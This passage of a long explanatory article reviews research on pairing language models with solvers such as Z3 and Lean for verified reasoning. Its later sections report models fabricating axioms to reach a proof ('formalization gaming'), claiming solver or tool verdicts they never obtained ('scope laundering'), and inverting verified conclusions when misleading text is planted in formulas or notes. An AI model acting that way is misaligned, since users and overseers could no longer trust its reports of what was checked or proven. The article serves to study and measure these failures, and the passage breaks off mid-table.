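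The paper has no evidence either way on deliberate additions. The model never sees the correct answer, and the software doesn't reward one verdict over the other. The software sends a program back when it fails to run or produces an ambiguous result, but never because a fact is false. A model can get through this loop by correcting its mistake or by deleting the line that caused the problem.

One of the paper's authors, who posts as barthelomew and wrote most of the interpreter, replied to several of the critics. The reply to ivanbakel began with the age of the results: the paper had used GPT-4o, and newer models did much better. Figures that the project published later that month bear this out. ProofOfThought's *Benchmarks* (2025) covers 100 StrategyQA questions with GPT-5, using both the JSON language and ordinary SMT-LIB. The error rates below follow from the published precision and recall:

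| | JSON, 2024 paper | JSON, GPT-5 | SMT-LIB, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Programs that ran | 82.4% | 86% | 100% |
| Right answers, of all questions | 54.8% | 68% | 84% |
| Answered yes when the answer is no | 54.0% | 20.8% | 11.9% |
| Answered no when the answer is yes | 8.6% | 21.1% | 22.0% |

The samples are small, and on the software's PyPI download page, *ProofOfThought*, the developers describe the runs as a way to notice whether they have broken something. Still, the fall in false positives from 54% to 21% or 12% is too large to attribute to chance. The newer model evidently writes programs that rule out false claims much more often, although the software still treats sat as yes.

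SMT-LIB did better than JSON on this test and is now the software's default. Barthelomew conceded in the discussion that models have trouble writing the JSON language. The researchers had designed that language so that people without training in logic could read it, so the switch to SMT-LIB makes the human checking that their guarantees depend on somewhat harder.

Barthelomew also pointed out that for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, answers from SMT programs closely matched the model's prose answers. This is good evidence that the translation preserves the model's answers, but weaker evidence that the axioms are true, because a factual error would appear in both the prose and the program.

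Another critic argued that a theorem prover applied afterwards only sorts the model's output and ensures nothing. In reply, barthelomew agreed that the problem was real and suggested measuring uncertainty and withholding doubtful answers. The follow-up paper measures uncertainty by comparing several programs for the same question. This should help when the model is guessing and its facts vary from one program to the next. If the model misremembers the same date every time, the programs will agree and the comparison will miss the error.

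The remaining reply was that people can set the rules in advance. Barthelomew gave the example of Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, where a company turns a policy document into rules, reviews them once, and then only tests answers against them. Barthelomew said that when the service calls an answer valid under the policy, it is right more than 99% of the time. A developer in the same thread described a similar project, in which a language model converts a firm's internal policies into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Engineers still had to review the conversions, and the project had not gone beyond a prototype.

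Later in the thread, a Hacker News commenter asked, "Who makes the rules?" For a refund policy, the answer can be the company that wrote it, and its staff can check the formal version before any customer asks a question. A question about Aristotle and laptops has no such policy behind it, so the system gets its axioms from the model when the question is asked. A person who knew enough to check those axioms would usually know the answer already.

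## Grammars of Formal Uncertainty: many programs for one question

Even when the facts a model recalls are hard to check, its programs may contain warning signs. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, the follow-up to Proof of Thought, Ganguly and colleagues had language models write many SMT-LIB programs for the same question and studied how the programs varied. Their idea is that a model will write much the same program every time if it understands the question, and odd or inconsistent programs if it doesn't. A system could then withhold answers whose programs look doubtful.

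### Genghis Khan and Julius Caesar

One of their examples is the question of whether more people are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The paper prints four programs for it. With shorter names, and comments added, Program 1 amounts to this:

```
(declare-const khan Int)     ; number of Khan's relatives
(declare-const caesar Int)   ; number of Caesar's relatives
(assert (> khan caesar))     ; Khan has more
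(assert (>= khan 1))         ; Khan has at least one
(assert (>= caesar 0))       ; Caesar's number isn't negative
(check-sat)                  ; sat
```

The first assertion states the answer to the question as a fact, and the last two exclude hardly anything. Z3 therefore only has to find two numbers with the first larger than the second, such as 1 and 0. If the model had written `<` instead of `>`, Z3 would have found 1 and 2 and again returned sat. The model's choice of sign determined the answer before the solver ran.

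A more charitable reading is that the inequality is the statement being tested, not an axiom. In that case, the `sat` result is no more informative than it was for Ana's refund.

Program 4 contains actual numbers:

```
(assert (> khan caesar))
(assert (= khan 16))         ; where does 16 come from?
(assert (= caesar 1))
```

The inequality here is redundant because 16 is already greater than 1. The solver checks only this comparison, and reversing the sign would make the program unsatisfiable. Neither number can be a count of living relatives. Perhaps 16 stands for children, or for millions of descendants, but the program doesn't specify which.

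All four programs include the inequality. Deleting it shows what the other lines contribute:

| Program | Khan's number | Caesar's number | Does the answer follow without the inequality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1 | at least 0 | no |
| 2 | small lower bounds only | small lower bounds only | no |
| 3 | at least 1,000,000 | between 0 and 500,000 | yes |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | yes |

In Programs 3 and 4, the answer depends on numbers that contradict each other if both programs count the same thing. The model evidently did not rely on any particular figure. All four programs still return sat, and "yes" is most likely the right answer. The programs vary a lot in names and numbers, but not in the line that decides the question.

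### Answers in text and answers through the solver

Ganguly and colleagues also tested whether writing programs helped. Five models answered four sets of questions, both in text and by writing SMT-LIB for Z3. StrategyQA requires models to recall facts, while the other three sets supply the premises. ProofWriter and ProntoQA give them as simple facts and rules, and FOLIO gives them as short passages in more natural English.

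| Accuracy (%), text → solver | StrategyQA | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3 → 79.8 | 88.9 → 94.2 | 100 → 100 | 94.5 → 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.9 → 67.2 | 80.6 → 58.0 | 72.0 → 51.4 | 93.3 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.8 → 77.6 | incomplete run | 100 → 48.4 | 92.5 → 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9 → 53.6 | 49.0 → 66.6 | 71.8 → 45.6 | 90.1 → 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 67.6 → 45.0 | 40.6 → 75.4 | 56.3 → 78.2 | 90.2 → 73.2 |

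The solver lowered accuracy in 13 of the 19 complete comparisons and raised it in five. The largest gain was 34.8 points, for Flash Lite on ProofWriter, but the model's score without the solver was lower than guessing would achieve on true-or-false questions.

Ganguly and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract gives a range from +34.8% on logical tasks to −44.5% on factual ones. But the −44.5 figure is o3-mini's result on FOLIO, which tests logic and supplies its premises. On StrategyQA, the only test set that depends on recalled facts, the largest loss was 22.6 points. So missing knowledge can't be the main reason for the worst results. Translating natural sentences into formulas was evidently hard for these models too.

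Some of the errors seem to come from reading sat as "yes", which the paper's discussion implies it still does. Flash Lite's programs answered "yes" to 482 of the 500 StrategyQA questions, although the correct answer was "yes" for only 219. On FOLIO, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 37 of 42 false statements when it answered in text and none when it used the solver.

DeepSeek-R1 failed in the opposite direction on ProntoQA. Its programs answered "false" for all 500 statements, so its 48.4% accuracy is the share of statements that were false. On a separate ProntoQA set of only true statements, the same model's programs had been right 372 times out of 500. This reversal suggests a fault in how the model wrote the programs for that run, or in how the software read them, more than an inability to reason.

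These models date from early 2025 or before. The stronger models in Wang and colleagues' later comparison lost almost nothing by using a solver. But it is still useful to know which programs are wrong, as long as some are.

### Measuring variation with a grammar

To find out, Ganguly and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three sets. They left out FOLIO because the models' programs for it were too unreliable. They collected 100 programs for each question and used software to break each program down according to the grammar of SMT-LIB.

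A grammar in this sense is a set of rules for building every well-formed program out of smaller pieces. A formula, for instance, can be a comparison, or "not" followed by another formula, or a "for all" statement. A probabilistic grammar also gives each rule a probability, which the researchers estimated from how often the programs used it:

p(rule) = number of times the programs use the rule / number of times they build that kind of piece

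They added 1 to the count of every rule, so that a rule absent from the sample would not get a probability of zero.

The Khan programs can serve as a small example, with a simplified grammar in which every assertion has one of four forms. Programs 1, 3 and 4 contain 11 assertions between them. Five use ≥, three use >, two use = and one uses ≤, which gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is:

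H = −Σ p log₂ p ≈ 1.79 bits

The entropy would be 0 if all the assertions had the same form and 2 if the four forms were equally common. A related measure, perplexity, is 2 to the power of the entropy. Here it is about 3.5, so the form is as unpredictable as a choice among three or four equally likely options. The grammar entropy of a set of programs is the average entropy over all kinds of pieces, weighted by how often each kind occurs.

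The researchers tried 25 measures. Some describe the grammar, such as how heavily its rules nest. Others are simpler, such as how often the solver's verdicts agree across programs, or how often the model's text answers agree with each other. The researchers also trained a logistic regression to predict errors from all the measures together.

It isn't always clear what the grammar measures mean. The main text reports that the nesting measure falls when the models sample more randomly, while an appendix reports that it rises. A measure can still help spot errors without a clear interpretation, and the paper tests whether these measures do.

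### Withholding the doubtful answers

Suppose a system has answered ten questions and ranked its answers from least to most uncertain, and that the fifth, ninth and tenth are wrong. Withholding answers from the uncertain end changes the error rate among the rest, which researchers call the risk:

| Answers withheld | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
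| 1 | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against the share of questions answered, and a smaller area under it means the measure ranks errors nearer the uncertain end. The curve doesn't have to fall steadily. In this example, after withholding the first two answers, the system withholds only correct ones until it reaches the confident mistake in fifth place.

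Another score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Here the wrong answer ranks as more uncertain in 18 of 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Random ranking would score about 0.5.

For answers through the solver, Ganguly and colleagues report results such as these:

| Model and questions | Measure | Risk with no answers withheld | Withheld | Risk among the rest |
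|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | grammar entropy | 22% | 5% | 18.9% |
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | logistic regression | 22% | 10% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, StrategyQA | logistic regression | 37% | 5% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, StrategyQA | average of selected measures | 37% | 50% | 24% |
| Flash Lite, ProofWriter | logistic regression | 18.7% | 5% | 16.0% |
| Flash Lite, ProofWriter | agreement of verdicts | 18.7% | 20% | 10.6% |
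| o3-mini, ProofWriter | logistic regression | 1.1% | 5% | 0% |

On StrategyQA the measures identified errors quite precisely. With 100 questions, the percentages imply that the logistic regression withheld ten of o3-mini's answers, eight of them wrong, and five of DeepSeek-V3's, all of them wrong. But the remaining risk is high. The regression missed 14 of o3-mini's 22 errors, and DeepSeek-V3 was wrong on a quarter of the questions even when it answered only half of them.

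According to the abstract, the method cuts errors by 14 to 100% while withholding few answers. The 100% comes from o3-mini on ProofWriter, where the starting risk of 1.1% corresponds to about one wrong answer in 94. Withholding a few answers removed that one error. The AUROC of 0.93 reported for grammar entropy on this task also depends on where that single mistake falls in the ranking, which is too little evidence to establish that the measure works. For DeepSeek-V3 on StrategyQA, withholding 5% of the answers reduced the risk by 9%, which is below the claimed range.

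The other figures are probably somewhat optimistic too. The researchers chose the share of answers to withhold by looking for a large reduction in errors, apparently on the same questions they used for the reported results. They also left out combinations of model and task where the programs did little better than guessing, reasoning that such programs contain no usable information about errors. The method has therefore been tried mainly where the programs were already fairly good.

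Grammar measures improved on the usual alternative, the probabilities that a model assigns to the words and symbols it writes. For DeepSeek-V3 on StrategyQA, grammar entropy reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for those probabilities. But for Flash Lite on ProofWriter, grammar entropy scored 0.54, while agreement among the solver's verdicts scored 0.74. Agreement is also easier to explain to a user, though both measures require many programs for each answer.

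### When every program makes the same mistake

All these measures treat variation as a sign of doubt, which can mislead in both directions. If a model writes "if A then B" in one program and "not A, or B" in another, the grammar entropy rises even though the two formulas are equivalent. Conversely, a model with the false information that Caesar had more relatives could reverse the inequality in all 100 programs without changing the grammar entropy. The entropy depends on how evenly the model's choices are spread, not on whether they are right.

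On the StrategyQA questions used for this analysis, o3-mini's text answers always matched the answers it reached through the solver, but 22% were wrong. A user who compared the two would have caught none of these errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in ordinary text answers to trivia and science questions. They call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. In two families of models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors did not decline, and became slightly more frequent on the science questions. If this also holds for programs, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

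Tan and colleagues then tested a measure based on how much samples disagree in meaning. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This difference follows largely from the definition, since self-consistent errors involve no disagreement.

Using a different model as a check looks more promising. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Training an error detector on a second model's internal states as well as the first's made it better at finding self-consistent errors in all the models the researchers tested. The detector needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers, as well as access to the models' internal states, which commercial services rarely provide.

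A better measure of disagreement would help with the false alarms. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compares programs by their behavior rather than their text. It also measures how much they disagree, because two programs that differ on one input out of ten are closer than two that differ on all ten. For SMT programs, a solver can also test whether two translations are logically equivalent.

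The most common translation may still be wrong. Acar and Goldweber had Claude Opus 4.6 write several SMT-LIB translations of each of 176 requirements on cloud systems, then used a solver to group the equivalent ones. All the translations were equivalent for only 24 requirements, so a system that answered only when they all agreed would answer very little. In a quarter of the 20 cases that experts judged, the formula chosen from the largest group would have allowed something that the requirement forbids.

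Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, had two language models independently formalize the requirements for several hardware designs. In all 45 cases where their formulas disagreed, at least one contained a real error. When they agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice, both times because they had read the same ambiguous sentence too literally. The samples are small, but disagreement was a more reliable sign of error than agreement was of correctness.

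One of Shashank's software tasks shows how widely models can share an assumption. A gift card has a limit of $500, a load of $100 or more earns a $5 bonus, and the program must reject any load that would take the card over the limit. The text does not specify whether the bonus counts towards the limit. Both formalizing models assumed that it does, as did all three models that wrote the software, so their programs rejected a load of $495.01 that the literal rule accepts. A shopkeeper might well prefer this reading, but the rule's author had not chosen it. The verification system approved all three programs until Shashank had another model formalize the reading in which the bonus does not count.

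## The contract study: invented assumptions and verdicts the solver did not give

Contracts leave a lot unsaid. Lawyers fill the gaps using background law and a sense of what the parties meant, which a solver can't do. *Know Your Limits*, the June 2026 study cited earlier on fabricated axioms, compares the conclusions of five language models and Z3 on the same clauses from real contracts.

The contracts are non-disclosure agreements, which are promises to keep information confidential. Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected 607 of them for *ContractNLI* and paired each with the same 17 statements, for example that some obligations survive the end of the agreement. Their labels record whether the contract entails the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

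### Relabelling under strict entailment

*Know Your Limits* replaced these labels with stricter ones. It applied the two tests from the kettle example, one for the statement and one for its negation. If the clause implies neither, the case is neutral, as Ana's refund would be.

Of the cases that changed label, 71 went from entailment to neutral, 18 went from contradiction to neutral, and only 20 changed in any other way. In one of the 71, the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The parties might have settled that purpose in conversation, so this does not strictly entail that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, though it seems to.

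The paper's sample sizes are inconsistent. It reports 400 relabelled examples, but the totals by label (153 entailments, 52 contradictions and 295 neutral cases) add up to 500. The researchers then added reworded statements that supply the missing assumption, which brought the dataset to 610. The paper also reports that always answering "neutral" would score 48%, and 295 is 48% of 610. These figures suggest 500 original cases and 110 additions, but the figure of 400 remains unexplained.

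In the companion paper *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, Wang and Gilpin (2026), two of the researchers, stress that the label changes are not corrections of errors. In their view, the old labels reflect legal interpretation and the new ones reflect logic. They credit the old labels to legally trained annotators, but Koreeda and Manning describe a computational linguist working with two crowd workers. Paralegals reviewed the 17 statements. The old labels applied to whole contracts, while the new study uses excerpts and leaves reasoning across clauses to future work. Some statements may therefore have become neutral only because the clause that supported them was outside the excerpt.

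Strict labelling was also hard for people. Two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81.0% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.627. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the chance agreement calculated from these two figures is about 49%. The annotators disagreed mostly about whether a case was an entailment or neutral, and a logician settled the disputes.

An example in their guidelines shows why such disputes arise. The first sentence says that a company may disclose confidential information to affiliates, and the second says that the company may disclose confidential information. The guidelines classify the second as neutral because it drops the restriction to affiliates. That is right if the second sentence means that the company may disclose to anyone, but if it means that the company may disclose to someone, it follows from the first. The annotator has to choose between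 "for all" and "there exists" before using logic to determine the label.

### The clause on returning materials

The study's main example of a bad translation uses a clause saying that, on request, "either Party shall be bound to return any and all materials". The document leaves the number of days blank. The statement to test is that the receiving party may keep some confidential information even after the return or destruction of such information.

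The translation added permissions, return obligations and survival clauses with no basis in the text. The clause does contain one return obligation, so the added ones presumably went further, perhaps by applying without a request. The paper describes these axioms but doesn't print them. A simplified version of the problem can still show what such additions do. Here are the clause and the statement:

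requested → ∀x (material(x) → mustReturn(x))

∃x (confidential(x) ∧ mayKeep(x))

The two formulas share no vocabulary, so the clause alone settles nothing. The verdict depends on what the translator adds:

| Axioms added to the clause | Verdict on the statement |
|---|---|
| None | neutral |
| Somebody has requested the materials; all confidential information is material; nobody may keep what they must return | contradiction |
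| The receiving party may keep one confidential archive copy | entailment |
| All obligations survive the end of the agreement | neutral |
| The return axioms and the archive copy together | none, because the axioms contradict each other |

The axiom allowing an archive copy is fabricated. Confidentiality agreements often allow such a copy, which may be why a model would add the axiom, but the parties have to grant that right and this clause doesn't. The survival axiom is equally unfounded. It does no harm here, but it would immediately prove another of the 17 statements, the one about obligations that survive termination.

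"Nobody may keep what they must return", by contrast, is a legitimate bridging assumption, because it only spells out what a duty to return means and a lawyer would hardly object to it. The assumption that all confidential information is "material" is more doubtful, since the clause may not cover something the recipient heard in a meeting. Neither the contract nor a lawyer's general knowledge can show whether anybody has requested the materials, because that depends on events.

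A translator can't avoid all such additions. In another example from the study, the recipient must on request return all tangible information, including copies, and confirm the destruction of electronic records. The researchers label the statement about keeping information as a contradiction, and most readers would agree. But the formulas contradict each other only if we assume that someone has made a request and that a duty to return information rules out a right to keep it. The strict labels therefore also depend on unstated assumptions, which the annotators evidently found too obvious to count.

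A shorter abstract of the study, also titled *Know Your Limits*, identifies the lack of a clear boundary between valid inference and unjustified assumption as the main problem, ahead of hallucination. The study's prompt illustrates this, since it asked the models to write assumptions from the legal context as explicit formulas. The models were therefore right to add axioms and erred only in which ones they chose.

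Wang and Gilpin would leave that choice to a lawyer. When a case comes out neutral, their proposed system would find the smallest set of extra axioms that would settle it, using what *Know Your Limits* calls minimal correction subsets. It would then ask the lawyer whether contract law or the context already establishes them. For the archive copy, the answer would be no unless another clause grants it. The proposal makes good use of a lawyer's time, but it covers only missing assumptions. If the model has already written the archive copy into the program, the case doesn't come out neutral, so the lawyer isn't asked about it.

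Logicians call an argument with unstated premises an enthymeme. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) have a language model write out the missing premise, which other software translates into logic for a solver to check. This at least lets people see the assumption. But checking entailment is a weak test of the premise, because "if the stated premise is true, so is the claim" would always pass. The study didn't test whether models invent axioms to get a proof.

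### Accuracy and false entailments

Each model classified the cases using four methods. The first was a plain prompt consisting of the annotators' guidelines. The second was a structured prompt that told the model to work through the steps of a translation into logic but return only a label. In the other two methods, the model wrote the formulas, which the model itself judged in one and Z3 judged in the other.

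The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of all cases in which a neutral case became an entailment:

| Accuracy (false entailments), % | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Model judges formulas | Z3 judges formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 (20.3) | 53.2 (28.9) | 83.0 (8.9) | 74.5 (3.9) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 (12.1) | 62.2 (23.7) | 64.2 (2.9) | 45.3 (1.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 (17.4) | 58.8 (20.4) | 65.3 (7.4) | 60.3 (8.2) |
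| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 (25.9) | 61.5 (26.2) | 69.1 (15.4) | 48.3 (12.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 (30.4) | 40.0 (42.9) | 58.6 (18.8) | 42.1 (11.3) |

The guidelines forbid outside legal knowledge, but with the plain prompt every model labeled many neutral cases as entailments. Wang and Gilpin call this assumption injection, meaning that the model fills a gap in its reasoning with an unstated inference. Claude did this in 20.3% of all cases, which is about 42% of the neutral cases if those make up 48% of the dataset. With Z3, the figure falls to about 8%.

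Z3 cannot add assumptions of its own. When it reports an entailment for a case labeled neutral, either the axioms are stronger than the clause, the goal is weaker than the statement, or the label is wrong. The researchers ruled out contradictory axioms by rejecting programs that failed a consistency check. The last column therefore roughly measures how often an unsupported translation changed the outcome. The rate ranges from 1% of cases for DeepSeek to nearly 13% for Qwen, and for GPT-OSS it is slightly higher than when the model judged its own formulas.

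The solver also missed many entailments. Under the plain prompt, DeepSeek labeled 9.8% of all cases neutral when they were entailments, and with Z3 this rose to 21.5%. For Llama, the rate rose from 4.2% to 27.3%. A missing bridging assumption causes this error, as does using different names for the same thing in the clause and the statement.

Part of the low accuracy with Z3 comes from programming failures rather than errors in logic. The models wrote their programs in Python, and if a program still failed after three rounds of repair, the researchers counted the case as wrong. This happened in 23.6% of DeepSeek's cases and 28.7% of Llama's, but in none of Claude's. DeepSeek's accuracy with Z3 was 45.3%, below the 48% it would have scored by always answering "neutral". Without the failed programs, its accuracy would be about 59%.

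Claude's result with Z3 calls for more caution than the others. For DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen, the listed errors and failed programs add up to within a point of the total error rate. Claude had no failed programs and its listed errors come to 12.0%, but its accuracy of 74.5% means an error rate of 25.5%. The paper doesn't account for the other 13.5 points. If most of those errors were false entailments, Claude's fall in false entailments from 20.3% to 3.9% would nearly disappear. The other four models' results support the general finding, since each model had fewer false entailments with Z3 than with the plain prompt.

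### Scope laundering

In the third method, the prompt asked the model to reach its classification "by running the solver". The researchers then compared its answer with Z3's verdict. The model often reported an entailment or a contradiction where Z3 returned neutral. They call this scope laundering, because it makes an informal judgement look like the result of a formal proof. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, and Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when invalid programs are excluded. The paper doesn't specify the denominator for these percentages.

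The models apparently had no solver to run. The paper mentions no tool that they could call, and it describes the model as reasoning directly over the formulas, in parallel with Z3, which the researchers ran themselves. Using a model in place of a solver is an established technique. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) lists earlier work in which models simulate the execution of SMT programs or take over when a Z3 program crashes.

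The models had no solver, so they could not have skipped a calculation they were able to run. The rates measure how often a model's guess at the verdict was more definite than the real verdict, not how often a model chose to pretend. A model that claimed to have run Z3 would still have made a false claim, and the proper reply to the prompt was that it had no solver. But the paper reports labels and quotes no replies, so it is unclear how many replies made that claim.

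Such measurements depend heavily on the software that connects the model to its tools. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs with wrong answers from 13 models that were supposed to use tools. In 0% to 42.5% of these runs, depending on the model, the model stated results that no tool had returned. Nearly all the commercial models' wrong runs without a tool call occurred because the model wrote its tool request and final answer together, and the software accepted the answer before running the tool. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with another interface.

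A verdict the solver did not give can still be correct. All five models matched the labels more often when they judged the formulas themselves than when Z3 checked them, and failed programs explain only part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the formulas contain English names, whose meanings Z3 ignores. A model can recognise from the names `mustReturn` and `mayKeep` that the two conflict, even if the program has no rule connecting them. Its answer may then fit the contract without following from the formulas.

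This may help a user who wants a good guess about a contract, but it is a serious fault in a system that is supposed to provide a proof, because the reader cannot tell which assumptions the verdict depends on. The models occasionally made the opposite error, missing an entailment or contradiction that Z3 correctly found, in 0.7% of cases for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude.

The remedy is to run the solver and show its actual output. The language model still has to explain that output to the user.

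### The narration gap

Huang and Deng divide the process into formalizing, deciding and narrating. In June 2026, they tested the narrating step by giving five open models a question, a small formula and a verdict from Z3. They explained in the prompt that unsat meant the property being checked held and sat meant it failed. Each model had to explain the result and end with two lines, one repeating the verdict and one giving the conclusion.

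The formulas had only 8 or 10 true-or-false variables, so the researchers could confirm every verdict without Z3. For sat verdicts, they checked the solution against each part of the formula, and for unsat verdicts, they tried all 256 or 1,024 combinations of values. Any wrong conclusion therefore came from the narrator rather than the solver.

Without misleading text, the models did this reliably. Four made no mistakes, and Llama 3.1 8B inverted the conclusion in 4 of 240 cases. Huang and Deng then planted misleading text, either inside the formula or in a note beside the result, as might happen when a system draws on documents that outsiders can edit. With this text present, the models gave the opposite of the verified conclusion in 61% of cases, ranging from 28% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B.

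In more than half of these inverted answers, the model repeated the correct verdict, so "unsat" appeared directly above a conclusion that contradicted it. Software that only checks whether the model copied the verdict correctly would accept such an answer, and a user who doesn't remember that "unsat" means the property holds might accept it too.

A model's susceptibility to planted text did not predict how it handled pressure from the user. In a separate test, a user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and reached the opposite result. Llama contradicted the verified verdict 62% of the time, but gpt-oss-20B, the model most easily misled by planted text, never did. DeepSeek-R1 8B kept trying to re-solve the formula itself and ran out of time.

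A warning in the prompt that the formula and notes were untrustworthy reduced the rate of inverted conclusions from 61% to 14%. Two planted texts written to get around the warning raised the rate again, to 43% and 22%. Huang and Deng therefore recommend that ordinary software compute the conclusion from the verdict and that the model supply at most the explanation. They prove that a monitor able to catch every inverted conclusion would have to compute the correct one, so the system could output that conclusion directly.

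This works only if the software uses the right rule to turn verdicts into conclusions. ProofOfThought already computes its answers this way, and its rule turns sat into "yes". The study also does not cover the strongest models or ordinary mistakes in explaining longer results, such as mistakes about which axioms a proof used.

Research on other tools suggests where ordinary mistakes are likely. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with lookup tools that always failed. On the 688 questions in the main analysis, 14.1% of replies either presented a value that the tool's output couldn't support or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. The rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, and zero when it reported an error. A solver that stops with an error is therefore probably safer than one that returns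 an empty result marked as a success. Requiring the model to declare first whether the lookup had worked cut the overall rate to 0.87%.

The wording of a successful result also affects what a model claims. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared tool outputs that hid their limits with versions that disclosed them. Agents overclaimed much less when the limits were disclosed, in all but one group of tools. In one case, a search returned 20 documents, and the model reported that the archive contained exactly 20. A bare "sat" can lead to the same kind of mistake. Software could replace it with a sentence such as "the axioms allow a refund but do not require one".

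Newer models can also contradict themselves without interference. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models mechanics problems, some of which they had made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as solved. Software that read only the status would therefore miss a flaw that an engineer would find by reading the whole reply.

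## The formalization gaming experiment: do models bend axioms to get a proof?

When an axiom has no basis in the source text, the model may have misread the text or added what the proof needed. *Know Your Limits* reported such axioms in its contract programs but did not investigate why the models wrote them. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) investigated this question. They gave 303 reasoning problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes told the models which verdict to prove, and examined the translations behind the proofs.

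Of the 303 problems, 203 come from FOLIO. Each of these has a short passage of premises and a conclusion that the premises make true, make false or leave uncertain. The other 100 are yes-or-no questions from the Multi-LogiEval dataset that take three to five steps of reasoning. Each model ran three times under every condition. If its code didn't compile, it received the error messages and could try again, up to three attempts in all.

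### Lean in place of a solver

Kim and colleagues used the proof checker Lean, not an SMT solver. Z3 searches for a proof on its own, whereas Lean checks a proof that the model has to write, along with the axioms and the goal. This is the refund program with the goal asserted as a fact, in Lean:

```
axiom Item : Type
axiom kettle : Item
axiom days : Item → Nat
axiom refunded : Item → Prop

axiom R1 : ∀ x : Item, days x ≤ 30 → refunded x
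axiom F1 : days kettle = 40
axiom G  : refunded kettle            -- the goal, as an axiom

theorem goal : refunded kettle := G   -- the proof just cites G
```

Lean accepts a rule or a fact stated in an `axiom` line, just as Z3 accepts one stated in an SMT-LIB `assert`, and neither system compares it with a source text. Whatever a model can prove in Lean by adding axioms, it can also prove in Z3. But a failure means something different in the two systems. When a model fails to prove a goal in Lean, the goal may not follow from the axioms, or the model may not have found the proof.

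Lean can also list the axioms that a proof depends on. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), which describes a computer-checked mathematics project, counts a theorem as a success only if its proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. That rule doesn't work for problems in everyday language, because every premise has to enter the program as an axiom. A fabricated axiom therefore appears in the list among many legitimate ones.

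### Errors that help a proof

The study sorts unfaithful translations into four categories, shown here with examples from the refund program:

| Category | What goes wrong | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | A formula misstates a sentence, for instance by reversing a condition or confusing "all" with "some" | "Refunded items came back within 30 days" instead of "items returned within 30 days are refunded" |
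| Fabrication | An axiom has no basis in the text, or is the conclusion itself | A loyalty scheme; the refund asserted as a fact |
| Omission | A premise is missing, or a condition within a premise | "All items are refunded", with no time limit |
| Contradiction | The axioms cannot all be true | The kettle came back after 20 days and after 40 |

The types of mistranslation come from earlier research on single sentences, including a study of 604,000 wrong translations by students. Kim and colleagues added the other three categories because a whole set of axioms can go wrong in more ways than one sentence can. Leaving out a premise usually prevents a proof, but leaving a condition out of a rule makes the rule stronger, as in the table, and can make a proof possible.

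They define formalization gaming as an unfaithful translation whose error allows a proof that a faithful translation would not. The definition depends on the outcome, not on intent, so it also covers accidents. Mistyping Ana's 40 days as 20 counts as gaming because it proves the refund, while mistyping it as 50 doesn't. A single case therefore reveals little about why a model made an error. It is more informative to test whether such errors become more common when the model is under pressure to produce a proof.

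### Telling the model what to prove

In three conditions, the model wrote the axioms, the goal and the proof in one pass. The baseline prompt left the verdict open and included three worked examples, one of which ended in "Uncertain". The directed prompt specified the verdict to prove and allowed the model to report failure. Each problem was run twice with this prompt, once to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false. The nudged prompt did the same but dropped the example of a failure and added a hint that "a straightforward literal translation of the premises may not be sufficient".

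In the baseline, between 94% and 98% of the definite answers were right, depending on the model and the problem set. The models answered "Uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases. When told what to prove, they reported failure about as often as they should have. On FOLIO, the answer key implies the rates in the second column:

| Failures reported on FOLIO (%) | Expected from answer key | Directed | Nudged |
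|---|---|---|---|
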